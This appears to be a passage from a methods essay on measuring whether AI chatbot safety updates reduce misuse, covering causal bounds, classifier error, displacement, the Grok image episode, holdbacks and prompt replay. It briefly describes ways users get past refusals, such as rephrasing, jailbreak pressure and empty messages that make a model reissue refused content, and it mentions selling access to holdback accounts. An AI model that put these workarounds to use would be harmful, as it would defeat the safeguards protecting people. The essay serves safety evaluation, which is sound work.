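An analyst without a usable control or covariate can still compare the release week with earlier weeks. If misuse had never moved by more than 4 per 100,000 from one week to the next, a fall of 14 in the release week would look unusual. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, turn this intuition into a bound.

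They start from studies that compare a treated group with an untreated one over time. In each period, the estimate is the sum of the treatment's effect and a bias δ, the amount by which the two groups would have drifted apart anyway. Before the treatment the effect is zero, so the analyst can estimate the bias from the data. Afterwards, they assume

|δ_{t+1} − δ_t| ≤ M̄ × (largest change in δ between consecutive periods before treatment)

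Setting M̄ to 0 rules out any new bias after the treatment starts, and setting it to 1 allows changes as large as the worst earlier one. Charles Manski and John Pepper used past changes in a similar way in a 2018 study of American laws on carrying guns. Rambachan and Roth note that their framework can also handle limits on how far a single group's average moves over time. For an update that reaches everyone, δ is then how much the misuse rate would have changed since the last week before release if there had been no update.

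In an invented series, the weekly misuse rates in the eight weeks before release are 50, 53, 51, 54, 51, 54, 50 and 53 per 100,000. The largest change from one week to the next is 4. The table shows the four weeks after release, with M̄ set to 1.

| Week after release | Rate | Change from 53 | Largest drift allowed | Range for the effect | M̄ that would erase the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
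| 1 | 39 | −14 | 4 | −18 to −10 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 36 | −17 | 8 | −25 to −9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 37 | −16 | 12 | −28 to −4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 36 | −17 | 16 | −33 to −1 | 1.1 |

In the first week, drift would have to be 3.5 times the largest earlier change to account for the whole fall. By the fourth week, weekly drift no larger than that earlier change could account for almost all of it, because the rule allows a further move of 4 each week and every move could be in the same direction. This method therefore has difficulty bounding slow effects, such as users giving up after repeated refusals.

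This series seems to fluctuate around 52 without drifting. An analyst who assumes it would have stayed within its past range of 50 to 54 could bound the effect in the fourth week between −18 and −14. That assumption is much stronger, and eight weeks of data give it little support.

For slow trends, Rambachan and Roth offer a second bound, which limits how much the slope of the drift can change from one period to the next. If the limit is zero, the drift continues in a straight line, as in a basic interrupted time series. This bound may suit the gradual ageing of a user base, but it doesn't suit an event on the release date, which is a sudden break.

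Knowing whether an event raised or lowered misuse also narrows the range. Suppose a new jailbreak began to spread in release week. It would have raised misuse, so without the update the rate should have been at least 53. With an M̄ of 1, the untreated rate in the first week then lies between 53 and 57, and the effect lies between −18 and −14 instead of between −18 and −10. The analyst has to be confident that nothing else pushed misuse down in the same week.

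### When the record is too calm or too noisy

The largest past change can come from a single odd week, and it is likely to be larger in a longer record. Rambachan and Roth suggest that an M̄ of 1 is a natural benchmark when there are similar numbers of periods before and after treatment. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets the analyst use the average past change instead of the largest. In the invented series the average is 3, so the multiple that would erase the first week's effect rises from 3.5 to 4.7 on the same data. A developer should therefore choose the measure and the length of the record before it sees the misuse rates after release.

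The bound can also be too narrow if the misuse rate was stable before release. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) cautions that the bound's width is proportional to the past changes the analyst happens to observe, while the later disturbance need not be small. The invented series is an extreme example. When it is grouped into four-week blocks, the misuse rate averages 52 in both blocks before release, so the largest past change is zero and the bound is a single figure, −15, whatever the value of M̄. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing a fixed limit, but the limit is valid only if it is large enough to include the real drift.

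Usually, though, sampling noise makes the past look more variable than it was. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 27,000 conversations a week, with roughly seven replies flagged for violent wrongdoing. Chance alone would typically change the rate by about 14 per 100,000 between weeks, which is more than the whole estimated fall of 9.0. A bound based on the largest of several such changes would be too wide to be useful. A developer using its full logs would have much less noise.

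Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals allow for noise in the earlier changes. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that these intervals tend to widen when the earlier data are imprecise. Researchers more commonly test whether the earlier changes differ significantly from zero, but that test is easier to pass when the data are imprecise.

### How far could the rate have moved by itself?

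Chad Hazlett, who developed the partial R² method with Carlos Cinelli, has also proposed a design that drops covariates altogether. *Estimating Causal Effects of New Treatments Despite Self-Selection* (2018) is about seriously ill patients who choose to take experimental drugs, often for reasons that nobody records. The design compares everyone diagnosed before the drug became available with everyone diagnosed afterwards, including those who didn't take it. The analyst then has to state only how much the average outcome would have changed between the two cohorts without the drug. Calling that change δ,

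effect on the treated = (observed change in the average outcome − δ) / share treated

Hazlett, Maokola and Wulf (2019), in *Inference without randomization or ignorability*, named the design the *stability-controlled quasi-experiment* and applied it to 26,715 HIV patients in Tanzania. After clinics began offering a drug that prevents tuberculosis, a quarter of patients received it. Fewer than 1 percent of patients who received the drug developed tuberculosis within a year, compared with 16 percent of those who did not. The estimated effect after regression adjustment was −15 percentage points, with a narrow confidence interval.

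But before the drug arrived, only 13 percent of all patients had developed the disease. If that rate would otherwise have stayed the same, about 3 percent of the patients who took the drug would have developed the disease without it. The drug's effect was then only −2 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to 5. Most of the apparent benefit came from the drug going to people at low risk.

The answer depends heavily on δ. Before looking at the data, Werner Maokola, a doctor who knew the programme, guessed that better reporting would have raised the recorded rate by 0.5 to 1 point a year. His guess implies a benefit of 7 to 13 points. Past trends in the clinics' records suggested a fall of about 0.3 points a year, which would make the estimated effect indistinguishable from zero. Hazlett and colleagues saw no reason to reject either view, and concluded that anyone who claims the drug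 worked must argue that tuberculosis was rising by at least 0.5 points a year.

When an update reaches everyone, the share treated is 1 and the effect is the observed change minus δ. In the invented series, the average rate falls from 52 before release to 37 afterwards, so the effect is −15 − δ. If misuse would have fallen by 5 without the update (δ = −5), the effect is −10. Someone who thinks the update did nothing has to believe that misuse would have dropped from 52 to 37 within weeks without it. A safety team can debate that claim more easily than a claim about a partial R².

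Drift biases the estimate more when few people use the new version. Suppose users can choose between the old and new models, a quarter of conversations take place on the new one, and the overall misuse rate falls from 52 to 47. With no drift, the effect on those conversations is −5/0.25 = −20. If the overall rate would have fallen by 2 anyway, the effect is (−5 + 2)/0.25 = −12.

According to Hazlett's 2018 paper, the assumption of a stable rate is most plausible when outcomes have been steady for years and no other treatment has changed. Hazlett expects changes in who gets a disease to be slow. Chatbots are much less stable, since their uses can shift within months and developers often revise their safeguards.

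### Drift within and between OpenAI's releases

Williams and colleagues provide the best published evidence on how much misbehaviour rates drift. They measured how much weekly rates in 20 categories, including disallowed content and misleading answers, varied while a single model was in use, and compared this with the change from one model to the next. To put common and rare categories on the same scale, they divided the larger rate by the smaller, so a doubling and a halving both count as a factor of 2. They excluded weeks with unusually few conversations, and all of GPT-5.4, whose sample covered only about two weeks.

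The median category varied more within a deployment than between deployments, so a small or moderate change at a release is weak evidence of an effect, even if it is statistically significant. Williams and colleagues list 27 release-to-release changes in disallowed content, with a median factor of about 1.5 and an upper quartile of about 2.2. Violent wrongdoing fell by a factor of 1.6 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is close to the middle of that list, and ordinary variation within a deployment could well be as large. The comparison is rough because the list covers only nine of the 20 categories and includes GPT-5.4.

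Above the 75th percentile, changes between deployments were larger than ordinary drift, so a big fall is harder to attribute to drift. OpenAI reported a 65 percent fall in poor replies in conversations about mental health, which is a factor of 2.9. Drift of the usual size probably wouldn't produce that, or an 80 percent fall, which is a factor of 5. But a change larger than any earlier drift shows only that something unusual happened around the release. In OpenAI's case, that could include the crisis hotlines and the rerouting of sensitive conversations as well as the new model.

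Small counts can also produce very large factors. The rate for extremism rose almost eighteenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, but the later rate amounts to four replies in a sample of 200,000 conversations.

Williams and colleagues warn that some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's own changes to the system prompt and other adjustments. The variation is therefore a poor measure of how much users change by themselves. It may still be a reasonable measure of how much everything other than a new model can move the rate, since a prompt edit could coincide with a release.

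Chance also contributes to the variation. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, a category such as self-harm would have one or two flagged replies in a typical week of the GPT-5.2 sample, so a single extra reply could double the weekly rate. This inflates the variation within deployments more than the changes between them, because the variation within deployments is measured from weekly rates.

A separate comparison avoids the problem of system-prompt changes. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 periods in the same test setting, so only the conversations differed. In the category with the largest gap, misbehaviour rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people bring to a chatbot can therefore change a category's misbehaviour rate by more than the fall in violent wrongdoing, even if most categories change less.

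### Events without a precedent

Past drift is a guide only to the kinds of disturbance that have happened before. Suppose that on the day of the update a rival releases a model with no safeguards, and many of the people who misuse the chatbot switch to it. If nothing like this happened in the eight weeks on record, the largest weekly change of 4 is no guide to how much their leaving reduces misuse. The analyst can raise M̄ to 3 or 5, but must then base the number on a judgement about the rival's launch instead of on the record.

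If the developer knows about an event, it is better to estimate the event's size directly. For example, the developer could count how many flagged replies before the release went to accounts that then stopped using the chatbot, although some of those accounts may have left because of the update. The developer can't make such an estimate for an event that nobody noticed.

Misuse probably drifts more around a release than in quiet weeks, so earlier releases that made no deliberate change to safeguards would be a fairer comparison. If misuse had moved by 10 per 100,000 at each of three such releases, a fall of 14 would be much weaker evidence of an effect than it seems next to a largest weekly change of 4. A developer may have very few such releases, because a new model usually refuses different requests from the old one, whether or not anyone intended it.

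## Which errors does a bound on confounding leave out?

A developer could measure every user trait, know about every event around the release, and still misestimate an update's effect. The robustness value rests on the assumptions that the covariates are the right ones to hold fixed, that the classifier detects misuse equally well before and after the release, and that the logs capture the same share of misuse in both periods. If any of these assumptions fails, even a very high robustness value doesn't protect against the resulting error.

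### How users respond to refusals

Users' reactions to a chatbot's refusals change the logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large collections of chatbot conversations to measure how refusals affect whether users send another message. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users continued in the two cases. Thirteen sets of conversations, each with a single model, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

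Most users who continued after a refusal kept trying to get an answer. Excluding empty messages, 58 percent of the messages after a refusal retried or rephrased the request. Jailbreaks and other forms of pressure made up another 20 percent, compared with 6.5 percent after an answered request. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41 percent of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to give.

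These users came from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so ordinary customers may be less persistent. But when users persist, an update can be much less effective than you would expect from the fall in the rate per reply. Suppose an update halves the rate at which a model helps with harmful requests, from 30 percent of replies to 15 percent. If each reply is an independent draw, a user who is willing to try ten times gets help 97 percent of the time before the update and 80 percent after it, a fall of only 17 percent.

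### Covariates measured after the release

If users leave because of an update, adjusting for the change in users can hide the update's effect. The invented tinkerers from earlier have 200 flagged conversations per 100,000, compared with 20 for everyone else. Suppose stricter refusals drive many of them away, and their share of conversations falls from 20 to 10 percent. The overall misuse rate then falls from 56 to 38 per 100,000, entirely because of the update. But if the analyst reweights the later conversations to match the earlier mix of users, the rate goes back to 56 and the estimated effect is zero. A sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding would miss this error because it doesn't come from an omitted variable.

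Adjustment can also produce an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the developer records warnings on accounts that make harmful requests, and the update leads the developer to issue them more readily. Neither users' behaviour nor the model's answers change.

| Users | Share of conversations | Flagged per 100,000 | Warning before | Warning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy misusers | 1% | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
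| Occasional misusers | 9% | 200 | No | Yes |
| Everyone else | 90% | 0 | No | No |

The overall rate is 38 per 100,000 in both periods, but the rate among accounts with a warning falls from 2,000 to 380, and the rate among accounts without one falls from 18 to 0. If an analyst reweights the later period so that 1 percent of conversations again come from warned accounts, the rate becomes 3.8 per 100,000, an apparent fall of 90 percent.

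A causal diagram shows what went wrong:

update → warning ← intent → misuse

The warning is a collider, because both the update and the user's intent affect it. The update and intent are unrelated among users as a whole, but holding the warning fixed links them, so the typical warned user is less intent on misuse after the update than before. Intent then biases the estimate as a confounder would. The bias formula covers this case in principle, but an analyst who knows that the same people used the chatbot in both periods would probably assume that intent was unrelated to the update.

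The developer can avoid both errors by recording users' traits before the release and following every account that existed then. It should count flagged replies per original account, so that someone who leaves counts as zero instead of dropping out of the data. Some accounts become inactive in any month, so the developer also needs to know how quickly misuse declined in an earlier group of accounts. It will still miss people who come back under a new account.

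### Less misuse on one platform

People who leave a chatbot after a safety update may continue their misuse on other systems. If the update removes 15,000 harmful answers a week from the chatbot and the same users get 9,000 of them elsewhere, overall misuse falls by only 6,000. The developer can see the drop of 15,000 in its logs but not the 9,000 answers users get from other systems.

The best evidence on this kind of displacement comes from online communities. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two groups that moved to their own websites after Reddit banned one and stopped most members of the other from posting. They fitted trend lines to daily activity for 120 days on either side of the move, leaving out the 15 days closest to it. Daily posts dropped by 55 percent of their earlier average in The_Donald, a pro-Trump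 group, and by 73 percent in Incels.

Posts per user rose by 31 and 123 percent because the people who moved had already been unusually active. When the researchers matched usernames across the sites, they found that these people tended to post less after moving. In The_Donald, posts about the group's favourite targets also became more toxic. The study doesn't count anyone who went to a third site.

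Displacement also depends on what alternatives exist. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, a 2025 study, notes that the rival site Voat was tiny when Reddit banned one group in 2015, but had grown and already hosted similar communities when Reddit banned QAnon groups in 2018. Someone refused by a chatbot today can switch to a rival chatbot or to a model that runs on a home computer.

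Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found no fall in activity. MrDeepfakes, a major site for fake sexual images of real people, closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images. They looked at sections for similar material on three other sites and compared each with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site. Over the next 23 weeks, activity exceeded the comparison by an average of 737 posts a week on one site, 103 in the AI section of another, and 3,294 on a request board on 4chan. They conclude that the activity mainly moved to other sites.

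But displacement probably explains only a small part of this growth. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The increase on the first site alone is more than five times that weekly rate, and it began in March, before the closure. Better image generators could have raised activity everywhere, including on sites unconnected to MrDeepfakes.

Harmful AI models move between sites too. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) catalogued 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for harmful uses. The day after the model-sharing site Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, many such models appeared on an archive site with no content policy. About 12 percent of the catalogued models were still available after their original site banned them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes an organised effort to re-upload more than 5,000 banned Civitai models of real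 people. These figures are counts of models, so they don't show whether people made as many harmful images as before.

### The limits on Grok

In December 2025, users of the social network X increasingly asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected 20,000 images that Grok made on X around the end of the month. Its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced further restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent.

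The paywall also changed who was making the images. Verified users made 22 percent of them before it and virtually all of them afterwards. If 10 percent of verified users' images and 65 percent of everyone else's had shown people in minimal attire before the paywall, the overall share would still have been 53 percent, and removing the unverified users would have produced the whole fall without any new safeguard in the model. Such a large gap between the two groups seems unlikely, but the published shares don't rule it out. Reweighting could not restore the earlier mix, because no unverified users remained.

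Some of the misuse may have moved from X to Grok's own app and website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on the day of the paywall that the standalone app still let people make images without a subscription. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, and people were still using Grok to sexualise images of individuals on 20 January. Nobody has published how many users switched.

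In a later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured misuse on X after the limits. They examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March in which Grok made an image. In about 3 percent, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. We can't subtract this from the earlier 53 percent, because that figure counted everyone in minimal attire, whatever the user had asked for.

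The study also shows that a few users can account for much of the misuse on a public image service, though private chats may differ. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of those who asked for images. Among those 839, 170 repeat users accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20 percent. If those nine had moved to the Grok app, measured misuse on X would have fallen by a fifth.

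### When the classifier misses more

Suppose users learn to disguise harmful requests as fiction. Real misuse stays at 100 per 100,000 conversations, but the classifier detects only 60 percent of it, down from 80 percent. Measured misuse then falls by a quarter, from 80 to 60 per 100,000. Keeping the classifier fixed doesn't prevent this, because the conversations have changed.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship:

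measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real misuse that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. If both are the same in the two periods, the false alarms cancel when the analyst subtracts one rate from the other. As *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a similar comparison, the errors then only shrink the measured difference towards zero. If either changes between periods, the change can create a measured difference where no real one exists.

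*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms are especially important when misuse is rare. A drop in the false-alarm rate from 0.015 to 0.006 percent could alone produce the whole fall in violent wrongdoing in the OpenAI samples. A new model could cause such a drop by writing in a different style, for instance by making the harmless purpose of an answer clearer.

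Classifiers can disagree sharply about a particular style of reply. Kireyev used two to identify refusals, and they agreed on 89 percent of replies overall. But in one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations, the second classifier rejected 82 percent of the first one's refusal labels, probably because the model often refused only in part. Larger logs don't solve this problem, just as they don't solve confounding. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes this point about labels from language models.

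### Human labels from both periods

The developer can correct for these errors by drawing a random sample of conversations from each period, mixing the two samples, and having people label them under one set of instructions without knowing which period each came from. It also runs the same version of the classifier on all conversations from both periods. For each period,

corrected rate = classifier's rate on all conversations + average of (human label − classifier's label) in the sample

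In the example above, the classifier misses 20 cases per 100,000 before the update and 40 after it. Adding the missed cases gives corrected rates of 80 + 20 = 100 before and 60 + 40 = 100 after, so the false effect disappears. This correction is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) describes a related method, *design-based supervised learning*, which applies the correction in a regression. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), this method remains valid however biased the machine labels are, if the researcher knows each conversation's chance of human review and none of these chances is close to zero. The human labels must also be accurate.

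Both periods need their own human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says a developer can estimate the classifier's sensitivity once and reuse it only if the classifier makes the same errors on every model. In the example, dividing both measured rates by the original sensitivity of 80 percent gives 100 and 75, so the false 25 percent drop remains.

When misuse is rare, the human check requires reviewing many conversations. At 17.9 cases per 100,000, a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about two cases. Reviewers can sample suspicious conversations at a higher rate, as long as the analyst weights each sampled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

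The Grok study shows why the weights matter. A language model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations, and a person who checked them confirmed 1,526, so 42 percent of the flags were wrong. To look for missed cases, Fontana and colleagues labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. In that sample, the model seemed to have caught about 98 percent of the positive ones, which is consistent with one miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. But about 47,400 conversations were unflagged in all, so one miss in 100 would imply about 470 missed cases, nearly a third of the confirmed total. A single miss is too little to estimate that number well, and a before-and-after comparison would need a good estimate for each period.

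*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how many human labels a study needs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets a developer check the results as labels come in and stop when the estimate is precise enough, without invalidating the confidence interval.

### Conversations that never reach the logs

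Human labels can correct errors only in conversations that the developer has kept and can analyse. Besides the exclusions described earlier, such as temporary chats and conversations with attachments, Williams and colleagues left out traffic from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and considered only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models. They say their rates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic".

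If the same share of misuse stays out of the logs in both periods, the percentage change is still right for the users in the logs. The trouble comes when an update changes that share. Suppose refusals make some misusers wary, and they switch to temporary chats or opt out of sharing their data. If the share of harmful conversations that enters the logs drops from 70 to 50 percent, logged misuse falls by 29 percent with no real change. Leaving false alarms aside,

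measured misuse = real misuse × share logged × share detected

If detection also falls from 80 to 60 percent, measured misuse drops by 46 percent.

Deletion has the same effect. Fontana and colleagues dropped 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because users or X had removed them. That is almost as many as the 1,526 confirmed cases. If every missing conversation had contained a sexualised image of a real person, the rate would have been 5.8 percent instead of 3. If X starts deleting such images faster after a rule change, Grok will therefore appear to produce fewer of them, even if it makes just as many.

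Retention rules can also leave researchers with an unusual sample, such as the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues used. Users rated potentially distorting conversations more favorably than average, so if satisfied users became more willing to leave a rating, the measured rate of such conversations would rise even if the conversations stayed the same.

A developer can count the excluded conversations in each period, but for rare misuse a worst-case bound based on that count is too wide to be useful. If 5 percent of traffic is in temporary chats, the bound has to allow for up to 5,000 violating conversations per 100,000, while the measured rate for violent wrongdoing is 17.9. The developer would learn more by checking whether accounts with violations before the release moved to temporary chats or opted out more often after it than other accounts did.

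## Which data and designs would narrow the bound?

Much of the uncertainty about a safety update's effect comes from comparing different people in different weeks. The developer decides who gets the update and when, so it can design the release to remove much of that uncertainty.

### Keeping some accounts on the old model

In a *random holdback*, the developer updates most accounts but keeps a few, chosen at random, on the old model for some weeks. Both groups are exposed to the same news, holidays and new jailbreaks, and on average they contain the same kinds of user. A rival's launch on release day could explain the entire fall in misuse in a before-and-after comparison, but in a holdback it affects both groups alike. Unmeasured traits can differ between the groups only by chance, and the standard error accounts for that.

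The main remaining problem is that some people can reach both versions. Suppose a holdback group of 1 percent of accounts keeps the old model, and people who dislike the new model's refusals move 1 percent of all misuse to those accounts. The holdback group's misuse rate roughly doubles, so the update appears to have halved misuse even though the total hasn't changed. The developer can make switching harder by choosing the accounts before it announces the update, keeping new accounts out of the holdback group, and linking accounts that share a payment card. It should also compare the holdback group's misuse rate with that group's earlier rate, because a sudden rise suggests that people have moved.

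The holdback can be small. If the updated group is much larger, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 24.9 to 15.9 violent answers per 100,000 requires

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.000249 / 0.00009² ≈ 241,000

conversations in the holdback group. If each account involved produces five flagged replies, the requirement is five times as high, about 1.2 million.

The ethical objection to a holdback is that the developer knowingly leaves a weaker safeguard in place, and the people whom the extra answers might hurt never agreed to an experiment. In this example, if the update caused the whole fall, the holdback would produce about 22 additional violent answers, or nearly 110 with the larger sample. But a holdback may also protect people from a bad update, since nobody yet knows whether the new version is safer. GPT-5.4, for example, gave fewer violent answers than GPT-5.2 but more than twice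 as many hateful ones. This defense is weak for a filter that has already passed strong tests, and any holdback would be hard to justify for help with biological weapons. The developer can keep its filters for the most dangerous requests on for everyone.

Someone could also exploit the experiment by opening many accounts, finding the ones that still answer a forbidden request, and selling access to them. Excluding new accounts reduces this risk, as does keeping the experiment short and setting a rule for stopping it early.

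Other companies have faced a version of this choice. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how the payments company Stripe uses models to stop fraud, which changes the outcomes it needs to evaluate those models, and how adding randomness to live decisions solves the problem. Randomizing is harder to justify for a chatbot, because an assault can't be undone the way a fraudulent charge can be refunded.

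AI developers can already assign updates to users at random, but this only helps with the outcomes they measure. Before fully releasing an update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The test missed that the update was excessively agreeable.

A *staggered release* in random order partly answers the ethical objection, since everyone gets the update within weeks. It can't measure slow effects, because the comparison ends when the last group is updated. If the order isn't random, for instance because paying customers get the update first, the groups can still be compared over the same dates, but they contain different kinds of people. Covariate benchmarks are most useful in this case.

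### Following the same users

A developer that has already given everyone the update can subtract each account's earlier misuse rate from its later one. This removes the influence of anything about the person that stays constant, such as skill at evading refusals. In the invented example where an advertising campaign brought in ordinary users, nobody's behaviour changed, so this comparison correctly gives an effect of zero. In the example where a web forum closed in release week, the same people's misuse fell from 110 to 70 per 100,000, and the comparison wrongly attributes the entire fall to the update.

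Intent changes too, as when someone spends a fortnight planning a scam and then loses interest. Economists know this problem from job training, where people often enrol just after losing income. Rohde and Hazlett (2023) point out in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* that such people might "get better on their own", which biases a comparison of the same people over time. A developer would have the same problem if it applied a stricter model to accounts just after a burst of violations.

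If some accounts received the update before others, the analyst can apply Cinelli and Hazlett's method to the changes. Rohde and Hazlett credit this version to Gibson and Zimmerman. The regression is

change in Y = τ × (change in D) + (changes in X)β + error

and the two partial R² values now describe how much an unmeasured factor explains of the change in misuse and of the change in exposure. The analyst no longer has to worry about fixed traits, unless their influence on misuse changes over time. This doesn't work if everyone got the update on the same day, because the change in D is then 1 for every account.

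### Outcomes that the update should not affect

A developer can adapt the placebo test that Imbens and Xu ran on the job-training data. If an update trains a model to refuse more violent requests, help with tax fraud might serve as the *placebo outcome*, provided that the same confounders affect both kinds of misuse. A fall in tax-fraud answers in the week of the update would suggest that something other than the update was affecting misuse.

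Methods that use placebos usually assume that the update has no effect on the placebo and that confounding is equally large for both outcomes. Rohde and Hazlett let the analyst relax both assumptions. With Y for the targeted misuse and N for the placebo,

effect on Y = change in Y − m × (change in N − effect on N)

The bracketed term is the bias in the placebo, and m is the bias in Y divided by the bias in the placebo. If the two outcomes have different scales, the analyst can instead use k, which is m divided by the ratio of the outcomes' residual standard deviations.

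OpenAI's production figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 illustrate the arithmetic. Violent wrongdoing fell by 9.0 per 100,000, and Williams and colleagues also report that non-violent wrongdoing fell by 1.8, from 13.2 to 11.4. If the new model had no effect on non-violent wrongdoing and m is 1, the effect on violent wrongdoing is −9.0 + 1.8 = −7.2. To explain the whole fall, confounding would have to be five times as large for violent wrongdoing as for non-violent wrongdoing, which corresponds to a k of about 4.

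The placebo is a poor one, which makes this result less reassuring. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI reports a significant improvement on its tests of illicit non-violent activity, so the new model probably affected the placebo. If the model lowered non-violent wrongdoing by 5, other influences must have raised it by 3.2, and with m at 1 the effect on violent wrongdoing becomes −12.2. The placebo is also noisy, since its fall of 1.8 has a standard error of about 2.8. The true change could plausibly have been −7.2, in which case an m of 1.25 would reduce the estimated effect to zero.

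If hateful content, which rose by 21.2, were the placebo instead, the estimate would be −30.2. Placebos are better suited to narrow updates, such as a new filter for one kind of request, because replacing the whole model can change nearly every category. The developer should name the placebos in advance.

Rohde and Hazlett try the method on the job-training data, with the PSID comparison group and 1975 earnings as the placebo. They argue for a k between 0.5 and 1, because the trainees had recently lost income and the gap would probably have narrowed by 1978. Those values of k put the effect between −$1,249 and $3,428. This range includes the experimental estimate of $1,671, which implies a true k of 0.81, but it is too wide to show that training helped. Ordinary covariate adjustment gave a loss of more than $5,000. With a cruder placebo, whether a man had a job in 1975, the true k was 0.33,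 so assuming a k between 0.5 and 1 would have excluded the true value.

The misuse rate before release can itself be the placebo. Suppose paying users get an update first and their rate falls from 20 to 12 per 100,000, while free users, still on the old model, go from 60 to 54. The effect is then

(12 − 54) − m × (20 − 60) = −42 + 40m

Setting m to 1 gives −2, the standard *difference-in-differences* estimate. If the gap between the groups would have shrunk by a tenth anyway, m is 0.9 and the effect is −6. At an m of 1.05, the effect is zero. The estimate is this sensitive to m because the groups started 40 apart. If the order had been random, they would have started at about the same rate, and m would hardly matter.

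### Running both models on the same prompts

*Fixed-prompt replay* takes the users out of the comparison. The developer runs the old and new models on the same logged prompts, and nobody receives the answers, so it withholds no safeguard. Williams and colleagues used the following procedure to forecast how a new model would behave:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
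2. Have the new model write the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those in real use.
3. Search the replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the classifier's instructions and calculate a rate for each category.
5. After release, run the same classifier on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

To estimate the update's effect rather than forecast a rate, the analyst has to run the old model on the same prompts through the same simulation as the new one. Flaws that affect both models equally then cancel. Without that run, the analyst compares a simulated rate with a real one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error of such forecasts at a factor of 1.5, about as large as the median change in disallowed content from one release to the next.

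The published results seem to include such pairs. For each release, Williams and colleagues list two replay rates without defining the first. The second matches their forecasts, so it comes from the new model on the old model's prompts. The first is almost certainly the old model re-run on its own prompts, a kind of run that their charts also include. On that reading, the rates per 100,000 are:

| Release and category | Old model, replay | New model, replay | Old model, production | New model, production |
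|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, sexual content | 56.2 | 37.8 | 53.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, violent wrongdoing | 14.8 | 6.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, violent wrongdoing | 26.2 | 15.9 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, non-violent wrongdoing | 19.7 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, hateful content | 14.3 | 25.1 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

For violent wrongdoing under GPT-5.4, the replay and production estimates agree closely. The rate fell by 10.3 on identical prompts, so a change in users can't explain it. The replay result is much better evidence than any robustness value calculated from the production rates, though still noisy. If each run covered about 200,000 prompts, the 95 percent interval for the change would extend from about −19 to −1. The developer could narrow that interval cheaply by replaying more prompts.

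### When replay and production disagree

In replay on GPT-5.1's prompts, GPT-5.2 produced a third less sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the rate in production rose by two thirds. Of the 13 changes in disallowed content of at least a factor of 1.5, this is the only one for which replay predicted the wrong direction.

The prompts appear to be responsible. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 37.8 on prompts from the GPT-5.1 period and 100.3 on prompts from its own. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have suggested that the new model was worse, when on the same prompts it was better. (OpenAI revised its simulation during the study, so part of the gap could be technical if the two runs used different versions.)

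But the new model may have helped to change the prompts. Each one includes the earlier part of the conversation, so prompts from the GPT-5.2 period contain GPT-5.2's own earlier replies. If users found that they could lead it on step by step, they would have steered more conversations towards sexual content. Let s be the share of the prompt shift that GPT-5.2 caused. Its total effect is then

(37.8 − 56.2) + s × (100.3 − 37.8) = −18.4 + 62.5s

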